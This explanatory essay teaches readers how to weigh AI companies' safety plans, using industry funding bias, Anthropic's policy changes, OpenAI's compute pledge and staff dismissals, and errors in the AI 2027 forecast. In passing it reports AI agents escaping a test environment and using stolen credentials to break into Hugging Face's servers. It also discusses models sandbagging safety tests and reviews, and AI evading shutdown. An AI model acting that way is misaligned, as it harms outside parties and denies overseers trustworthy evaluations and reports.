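Medicine has some of the best measurements of how an interest in the outcome affects research. Manufacturers pay for many studies of their own products and others fund the rest, so researchers can compare the two. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled these comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

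Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies of a drug favoured it, about two thirds of the manufacturer's studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Four papers compared reports of harm, too few to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed on this.

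The usual signs of a badly run study don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments fairly, following them up and reporting all the outcomes, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Part of the gap could be innocent, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98).

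Readers of an AI company's risk report can guard against that last problem by reading the test results before the company's conclusions. The figure of 1.34 doesn't apply to these reports. Drug trials follow established designs, while AI developers largely choose their own tests, which leaves more room for bias. On the other hand, some of the people who write risk reports took the job because they were worried about AI.

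### Who gains from which claim

The sums at stake in AI are very large. Fortune reported in May 2026 that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a 0.01% stake would be worth about $97 million. By late October the company had filed to go public. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that people wrote long replies to the company's reasoning without mentioning its leaders' finances. The commenter pointed out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would become a billionaire when the company went public, and that Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, would benefit through marriage.

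Interests also affect which arguments people find convincing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company has more influence on its rivals if it is ahead of them, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He may be right about the influence, but a company that cared only about profit would also welcome the conclusion that it should lead, so the argument needs better support than most.

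Campaigners and nonprofits have interests too. Donors who fear AI are more likely to give when the danger looks close, and a group that has warned of disaster for years would lose standing if the danger faded. Campaigners also choose when to speak out. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), while Anthropic was preparing its share sale, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The timing doesn't make the charge false. Governments prefer terms that bind a rival more tightly than themselves. An official who says inspectors could never catch the other country cheating may be right, or may not want inspectors in their own country.

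| Author | Gains if readers believe that | Deserves extra belief when saying that |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff with shares | The company's safeguards are good enough | One of the safeguards failed |
| Campaigners and safety nonprofits | The danger is close | A danger they warned about hasn't appeared |
| A government competing with another | The rival would cheat | The rival has kept to its agreements |

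### Why admissions count for more

A reader who ignored everyone with an interest would ignore most of the well-informed people. Only insiders see how many chips a safety team receives or how often a monitor misses something, so a disinterested outsider may have nothing to report. It is better to listen to insiders but give some of their claims more weight than others.

Suppose a company's safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, the company will say so 95 per cent of the time and report a flaw the other 5. If it doesn't work, the company will still say that it does 70 per cent of the time and admit the flaw the other 30. A reader who is told that the safeguard works should then raise their confidence in it from 50 per cent to only about 58, while a reader who is told of a flaw should be about 86 per cent confident that it doesn't work. Courts reason in a similar way when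 they admit second-hand evidence of something a person said against their own interest.

Anthropic made such an admission in October 2024. In a public log of changes to its safety policy, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It added that these lapses posed minimal risk. The admission is more credible than the reassurance, although the same people wrote both.

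Some admissions do a company little harm. When it calls its new model dangerous, it also tells customers how capable the model is, and admitting to a delay of only three days makes it look candid.

Costly actions are usually better evidence than words. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living. Calvin listed nine things that seemed at odds with Anthropic's stated values, including $500 billion in computing deals, the loosened policy, and a letter to Congress that blamed a faulty set-up for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money. It had backed an AI safety law in California when regulation was unpopular, fitted strict filters against biological misuse, and refused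 to sell to companies based in China. He agreed that Anthropic had handled some of Calvin's examples badly.

Neither man put a value on the items, so the lists are hard to compare. Anthropic's latest sacrifice is also hard to value. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reported that the company said on 30 November that it would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 engineers to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in releasing new advanced models, which is a different sacrifice. OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its own next model, and if both companies wait, neither falls far behind the other.

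### Whether staff can speak freely

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company could take back a former employee's shares if they broke the agreement or refused to sign it. Chief executive Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and would have it changed, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But while it stood, readers couldn't tell whether former employees who didn't criticise the company had no complaints or were afraid of losing their shares.

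Current staff also have jobs to protect. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

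OpenAI said that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

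The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but wouldn't put that in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring the Astra model. They said colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and they feared that OpenAI would use the case to restrict outside auditors.

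Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons to withhold the details. The researchers have their own reputations to defend. An independent reviewer could read the internal investigation and report whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs, but neither account mentions such a review.

The case still affects how much weight a staff endorsement deserves, because that weight depends on what the remaining employees think would happen to them if they objected. Suppose ten safety researchers know that a plan is unsound, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of saying so in public. All ten would stay silent only about 3 per cent of the time, so their silence would be good evidence that the plan is sound. If fear cuts each person's chance of speaking to 3 per cent, all ten would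 stay silent about 74 per cent of the time, and a reader could learn very little from their silence. Their criticism would become more valuable, because they would be taking a risk by making it.

Written protection for staff who speak up helps if they trust it. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety rules, and in 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. A published disagreement by someone who still works at the company a year later would be a stronger sign that staff can speak up safely.

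### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 per cent. Its budget came from the ordinary quarterly allocation, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the final year. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation,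 puts the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. It later told a group of US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, and that it was still honoring the pledge. OpenAI did say in the original announcement that many teams would contribute, and the four years don't end until July 2027. So there is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, but whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what counts toward the pledge, which it never publicly defined.

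The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's supply triples each year, 20 per cent of the original amount is about 7 per cent of the total after one year, 2 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after three. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise in full while devoting only a tiny part of its current resources to the problem.

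### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test of commitment than the compute pledge, because the company publishes every version. The first, in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy allowed an exception in extreme emergencies, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe.

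| Version | Main changes | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; wider escape clause | Anthropic had just missed the three-month deadline |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Required security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The security standard first came into force that month |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; protection against state-backed thieves becomes a recommendation to the industry; lower threshold for automated research removed; risk reports and a public roadmap added | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that lower threshold |
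| 3.1, April 2026 | States that Anthropic is still free to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Outside review was still at the pilot stage |

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous either, so crossing a threshold didn't persuade anyone else to act. Second, American politics had turned towards competition and growth. Third, a company couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had found that the highest level of protection against theft was "currently not possible".

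Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave a franker account. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the security those thresholds required ready in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone. He also said that the prospect of such a costly pause was distorting the company's judgement of whether a model had crossed a threshold. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for letting people believe it had bound itself to pause.

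One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said the Responsible Scaling Policy would be binding even if the company later wanted to change course. Karnofsky answered that his own writing had always allowed for exceptions, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to such commitments from AI companies.

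Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research centre GovAI, were critical at first but became more favourable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. They had always doubted that it would really pause. They preferred an open change because keeping the promise to pause and then using the escape clause would give Anthropic a motive to play down the danger of its models. But they also note that the new reports and goals rely largely on Anthropic's assessment of itself.

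### Revision or retreat

Authors ought to change a plan when they learn that part of it doesn't work. A reader has more reason to worry when they weaken a rule just as it is about to work against their interests. A single change can fit both descriptions, so it helps to ask whether the new evidence justified a weaker rule.

The main new evidence for version 3.0 was that tests gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had faced the same ambiguity in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. It responded then by switching on stronger safeguards, which was a manageable burden. The next level might have required a pause of years, and this time Anthropic removed the requirement. Since the tests were ambiguous both times, they can't explain why the responses differed, but the greater burden of a long pause can. The political argument was hardly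 new either. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" as a reason.

Version 3.0 therefore looks mostly like a retreat from a promise that was about to become expensive to keep. But Anthropic made the change openly, before it needed to, and a company that expects to break a promise does less harm by saying so early. Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is also a serious argument against rigid promises, since readers rely on those same judgements in risk reports. The delay Anthropic announced in November shows that it will sometimes slow down without having promised to. But it alone decides how long to wait and what has to improve first, so nobody outside the company can hold it to either.

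The May 2025 change is harder to classify. Karnofsky says that people at Anthropic had disagreed all along about whether the security standard covered sophisticated insiders, and that covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available. The company may have been clearing up a confusion, but it chose the less demanding reading in the month when the answer began to matter.

A better public record would make such cases easier to judge. For each promise, it would include the exact wording, a way to measure success, a deadline and the circumstances that would justify a change, all written before anyone knew how hard the promise would be to keep. When the author changed a promise, the record would also show what the old wording would have required on that day. Quarterly figures for safety computing would have settled most of the argument over OpenAI's 20 per cent promise. Anthropic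 publishes marked-up copies of most new versions, but readers have to work out what the old rules would have required.

The company's archive of roadmap goals comes closest to such a record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a February 2026 goal to build an internal system that could break through the company's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic compared the system with bounties it had run from April to September and declared the goal met on 6 October. The promise was specific and had a test and a date, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. It was also a promise to build something useful, which is easier to keep than a promise to hold back a profitable model. The six-week delay would be a more informative entry if Anthropic published what it intended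 to fix and didn't start training until it had fixed it.

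## Checking a plan without expert knowledge

A reader can check the plan itself as well as its authors' credibility. Many mistakes in technical documents have little to do with the technical subject, such as a number that doesn't match its source, two pages that disagree, or a calculation that gives a different result when repeated. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal, a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI and was working in spare time, found mistakes of all these kinds in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters replied in detail, so readers can see which objections held up.

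### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". They meant an AI that codes 30 times as fast as the company's best research engineer, with the company able to run 30 copies for every research engineer it has.

The simpler of their two methods starts from METR's measure of an AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete with a given reliability. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the required horizon at 1.5 months and Lifland set it at 10 years. Each gave a 40 or 45 per cent chance to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They ran the calculation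 many times with different values, and both got a median of 2027.

Their second method, which Lifland trusts more, estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for harder things, such as working in huge codebases or without constant feedback.

### Following a number to its source

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and concluded that AI would match the best humans in 2026. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal checked the forecast's code, which is only about 300 lines long, and found that it used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Most readers would assume that it used the result from the curve. The curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland had entered September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic August 2025 to November 2026.

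At first titotal called this a falsehood, believing that the document never mentioned the chosen dates. They were in a table titotal had overlooked, so titotal apologised and withdrew the charge, but still thought the text gave the wrong impression. Lifland agreed to make it clearer but defended the practice, because a forecaster may know things that the curve leaves out. That is reasonable, but it makes the date an expert's guess, not a measurement, so the reader has to ask how good that expert's guesses usually are.

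Most readers can't search code, but they can do the same check with footnotes, following a figure back until they reach a measurement, a calculation or somebody's guess. If it is a guess, they can write down whose it is.

### Finding parts that disagree

According to the caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website, each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, but the forecast used 10 per cent. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out METR's two earliest models. Anyone could have noticed this by comparing the two documents. When titotal asked which version of the forecast had produced the curve, it turned out that none had. Lifland then plotted some real simulations, agreed that the graph didn't represent them, and apologised. By then Alexander and Kokotajlo had both used versions of the graph in public to argue that new models were on trend.

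Another contradiction took some mathematics to find. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI tools were already speeding up research and that the speedup would grow. titotal ran their formula backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Elsewhere in the same document, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster.

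That December, the authors published a correction describing a bug in the formula. A multiplier of 1.1 means that research goes 10 per cent faster than it would without AI. They had meant the gain, 0.1, to grow exponentially until it reached 7.5, but the code applied the growth to the whole 1.1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Run backwards in time, the faulty formula also gave multipliers below 1, which the intended formula never does and which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug shifted the median date by about nine months.

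titotal also found an argument that pointed the wrong way. The authors had noted that companies now release models about a month after the main stage of training, compared with seven months for GPT-4, and took this as a sign of accelerating progress. But if the older models waited longer for release, they existed earlier than a graph of release dates suggests, and real progress has been slower than it looks. The authors withdrew the argument.

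### Redoing the arithmetic

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, however short it was at the start.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. With the simulation's central values, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings and 44 months. The curve then goes from 15 minutes to infinity in the one remaining month.

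Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the case for it is strongest for long tasks. This is a fair objection, because assumptions are often linked, and changing only one can produce a scenario nobody believes. But the test showed how much the date depended on the choice of curve. In his next version, Lifland made superexponential growth more likely to begin once AI could already do long tasks.

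Authors sometimes report a test of this kind themselves, and readers can then check the range they tried. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that changing the highest possible RE-Bench score made little difference to their forecast. They had tried ceilings from about 1.75 to 2.25, all above the 1.5 that AI had to reach. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. titotal's alternative, which estimated the ceiling from the data, had its own problem, because the fitted curve levelled off at about 0.5 when known solutions already scored 1.0.

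### Changing one assumption

*The practical value of flawed models* tried setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero, because the assumption looked suspicious. Lifland said this made a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, but still left the chance above 10 per cent. titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which of METR's 11 data points to trust. The curves' dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

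The team's newer method is simple enough to test with a calculator. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues estimate how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. They assume that the gain (the multiplier minus one) keeps doubling at a steady rate until AI can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a multiplier of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a multiplier of 20 at full automation. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives:

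| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Time from August 2026 to full automation of coding |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Full automation needs a multiplier of 32 | 25 months |
| Programmers now work 4 times as fast | 13 months |
| Programmers now work 1.04 times as fast | 44 months |

Raising the multiplier at full automation by more than half adds only four months, even though it looks like the most speculative number. The present multiplier matters much more and the evidence on it conflicts, so it is the number most worth asking the authors about. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, who probably overestimate. The estimate of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study. METR thinks the study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

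Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date: this one, the older time-horizon method and one based on revenue. But he had supplied the guesses for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate measurements would be. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the numbers.

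### What the authors changed and what they still dispute

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits "a few outright errors". Fixing the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In December 2025 they added a notice to the old forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

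They also published a replacement that month, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, mainly because it projected less help from AI along the way. While rebuilding the model, they discovered that they had unknowingly assumed in the old version that improvements to AI software never get harder to find. An outsider can sometimes catch an assumption like that by asking what would have to stay constant for the calculation to work.

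The remaining dispute is about how much evidence a model needs before anyone should use it. titotal wants it either to match past data or to have strong theoretical support, and thinks a complicated model with neither is worse than a simple one. The authors say there isn't enough data for that, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes titotal's probing but says titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. Both sides could be right, since a rough model can help its authors think while giving readers little reason to believe the result.

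titotal was right about much of the model, but that didn't make the forecast wrong. The team's dates moved later after the corrections and then earlier again, mostly because of evidence that hadn't existed when titotal wrote. Finding an error shows that an argument doesn't support its conclusion, and the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

In this case, the dates in the story had always had other reasons behind them. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline model mainly explained the authors' thinking and didn't produce the dates, which would have taken a great deal of rewriting to change. The modelling did influence the authors' views. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 largely because of an early version, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of the corrections. It helps to ask authors whether a calculation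 led them to a number or came afterwards, because checking a calculation that came afterwards tests only their explanation.

### Asking what would change the authors' minds

Kokotajlo gave an unusually clear answer to this question in December 2025. He said he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He also thought benchmark progress would probably slow within a year or two, and said he would move his dates earlier if it didn't. By September 2026 the leading company's revenue rate had more than tripled since the end of 2025, and he had moved his forecasts earlier during the year.

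Readers can also ask what evidence would make an author give up a claim in a plan. An author who says that inspectors can trace nearly all AI chips, for example, should be able to say what the inspectors would have to find, or fail to find, in the first year to change the author's mind. An author who can't think of anything is probably only hoping that the claim is true.

### Scoring plans against a list

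These checks can take days for one document, so someone comparing a dozen companies needs a list of criteria to apply to all of them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 more specific indicators. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could assess both. Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F.

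Graders judging credibility, for example, ask whether the company explains step by step how its measures would prevent a catastrophe, whether evidence supports those steps, and whether relevant experts agree. Robustness includes safety margins, backup measures and efforts to find the framework's weak points. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that outside researchers could give the grades in a survey, discuss them in a workshop and then revise them, or do an audit with access to confidential material.

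The paper proposing the rubric concedes that many of the criteria require judgement, which limits who can credibly apply them. A rubric like this therefore helps experts organise their opinions, but novices still need experts. This one also weights all seven criteria equally, though they are unlikely to be equally important.

The nonprofit SaferAI published a much more detailed assessment in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. A reader who doubts the results can pick ten scores, read the supporting quotations and decide whether the scores are fair.

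Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
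| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score using only commitments that at least one competitor had already put in writing. Companies can't excuse weak commitments by claiming that better ones are impossible, though a company could copy the words without changing what it does.

A non-expert can easily recognise some of the gaps. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger nobody has listed yet. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. On losing control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. They often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, but did not make clear who would decide. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal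 audit.

The wording of companies' safety plans matters more now that governments rely on it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break.

Stelling and colleagues say they measured whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A careful company that publishes little could therefore score low, while a company whose safeguards don't work could score high. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also the lead author of the proposal that supplied the benchmark, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's own view of good risk management. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause two months later, so its score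 of 34 per cent applies to a framework that no longer exists.

An average can also hide a critical weakness. Suppose a framework has four equally weighted parts and scores 80 per cent on three of them but zero on protecting the model from theft. It averages 60, ahead of a framework that scores 55 on everything, but its other strengths would not stop a thief. Readers should check the scores for the claims they have already marked as critical before looking at the total.

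### Whether the frameworks claim too much

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a more basic objection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the source of the draft treaty, published the paper in 2025, but the views are the writers' own and not the institute's. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that the companies mostly list the dangers they can foresee and explain how they will guard against those. They compare this to crossing a minefield by avoiding the mines you can detect. A sensible person would also work on better detectors and allow for the mines that go undetected.

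They want companies to estimate their chances of failing to foresee a danger, notice it in tests, or contain it, and then to publish the total risk that remains. Tests can't provide these estimates, because they show only the minimum a model can do. None of the five companies described a process for producing such estimates.

Collman and colleagues also apply two checks that anyone can use. One is to add "we believe" wherever a company states its own assessment as fact. "The ASL-2 Standard is appropriate" for current models then becomes the weaker claim "we believe the ASL-2 Standard is appropriate". The other is to look for exceptions to sweeping promises. For example, Anthropic said it would make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger wasn't understood well enough.

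The best reply is that nobody has data on dangers that nobody has imagined, so a number for them would only look scientific. titotal made a similar complaint about *AI 2027*. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as a good example of an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, but NASA has also produced a notoriously unreliable estimate. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

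That example also supports Collman and colleagues. Because the managers had given a number, Feynman could show that they were overconfident. When a company calls a risk "very low", readers can't tell if it means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the company never has to admit it was wrong. A wide range with an honest explanation would be better than a falsely precise number or an adjective. Companies can reasonably leave such estimates out of a framework, which sets procedures, and put them in their risk reports. Readers would still have to judge whether the risk is acceptable, but they would know how large the company thinks it is.

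### Using AI models as checkers

An AI model can now do much of this checking. A reader who can't program can ask one to run the *AI 2027* code with a different starting value, which in 2025 took a physicist or a determined Reddit user. Models can also compare two versions of a policy or collect every sentence in which a company writes "may consider". These are good tasks to hand over because the reader can check the answers against the document.

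Deciding which parts of a plan matter most is harder to delegate to a model, because nothing in the document shows whether the answer is right. A reader who asks a model for the plan's most important weakness may get a fluent answer about a minor one. It is safer for the reader to choose the critical claims first and then have the model examine each one.

Models also tend to favour their own output, so if one helped to write the plan, a different model should check it, ideally one from another developer.

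A more worrying possibility is that a model "sandbags", or deliberately does worse than it can. Collman and colleagues think highly capable models will probably be able to do this in safety tests, and Stelling and colleagues warn that AI systems might hide dangerous abilities this way. Both groups were writing about tests of the model itself, but a model could also sandbag when it checks a safety plan.

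A reader who asks a model to list the errors in a plan and gets a short list can't tell whether the plan is good or the model searched poorly. The reader can test this by planting some errors in a copy of the plan before giving it to the model. If the model finds six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, it is probably catching about 60 per cent of errors, which suggests the plan has about 15 real errors, six of them not yet found. The true number could well be higher, since planted errors tend to be easier to find than those the plan's writers missed.

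Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a review by Claude. Claude knows the subject and can read the whole document closely, but Anthropic trained it, and whether Claude models can be trusted is one of the report's main questions. A Claude with something to hide would probably approve of a sound report just as a well-behaved one would, so its approval should hardly change a reader's mind. Any specific flaw it points out is more useful, because a person can check the flaw without trusting Claude.

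## Weighing experts who disagree

After a reader sets aside authors who lack relevant experience, have poor records or have something to sell, several credible experts may remain. They will disagree on most of the important questions about AI.

### How far apart they are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent. If AGI does arrive, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median of 2047. An expert who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only about a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, whereas Anthropic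 has predicted it by early 2027.

Some of the gap comes from definitions. Anthropic meant AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates in most fields. The panel's AGI must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute also asked when most panellists would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does. But definitions can hardly account for a gap of more than twenty years. An AI that could do a Nobel laureate's work would presumably help to automate the remaining occupations, and the median expert still thinks this is unlikely to happen by 2039.

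People who work on AI safety disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, found the field "more split" on many important questions than an outsider might think. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, while two rejected it. Four worried most about reckless AI companies, but another worried more about people misusing openly released models.

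Not every topic came up in every interview, so someone missing from one of these counts didn't necessarily disagree and may never have discussed the question. Everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk from AI fairly seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

### Two months of argument

Experts might disagree only because they haven't properly heard each other's arguments. To find out what was driving the disagreement over AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 superforecasters and domain experts for a study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2025). Eleven were domain experts who were worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent about two months in spring 2023 reading, debating and looking for questions that might change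 their minds.

The two groups hardly changed their forecasts. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had produced a similar result the year before.

The institute also asked which events before 2030 would bring the groups closer. One of the best candidates was a finding by an evaluation group such as METR that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point, averaged over the possible answers.

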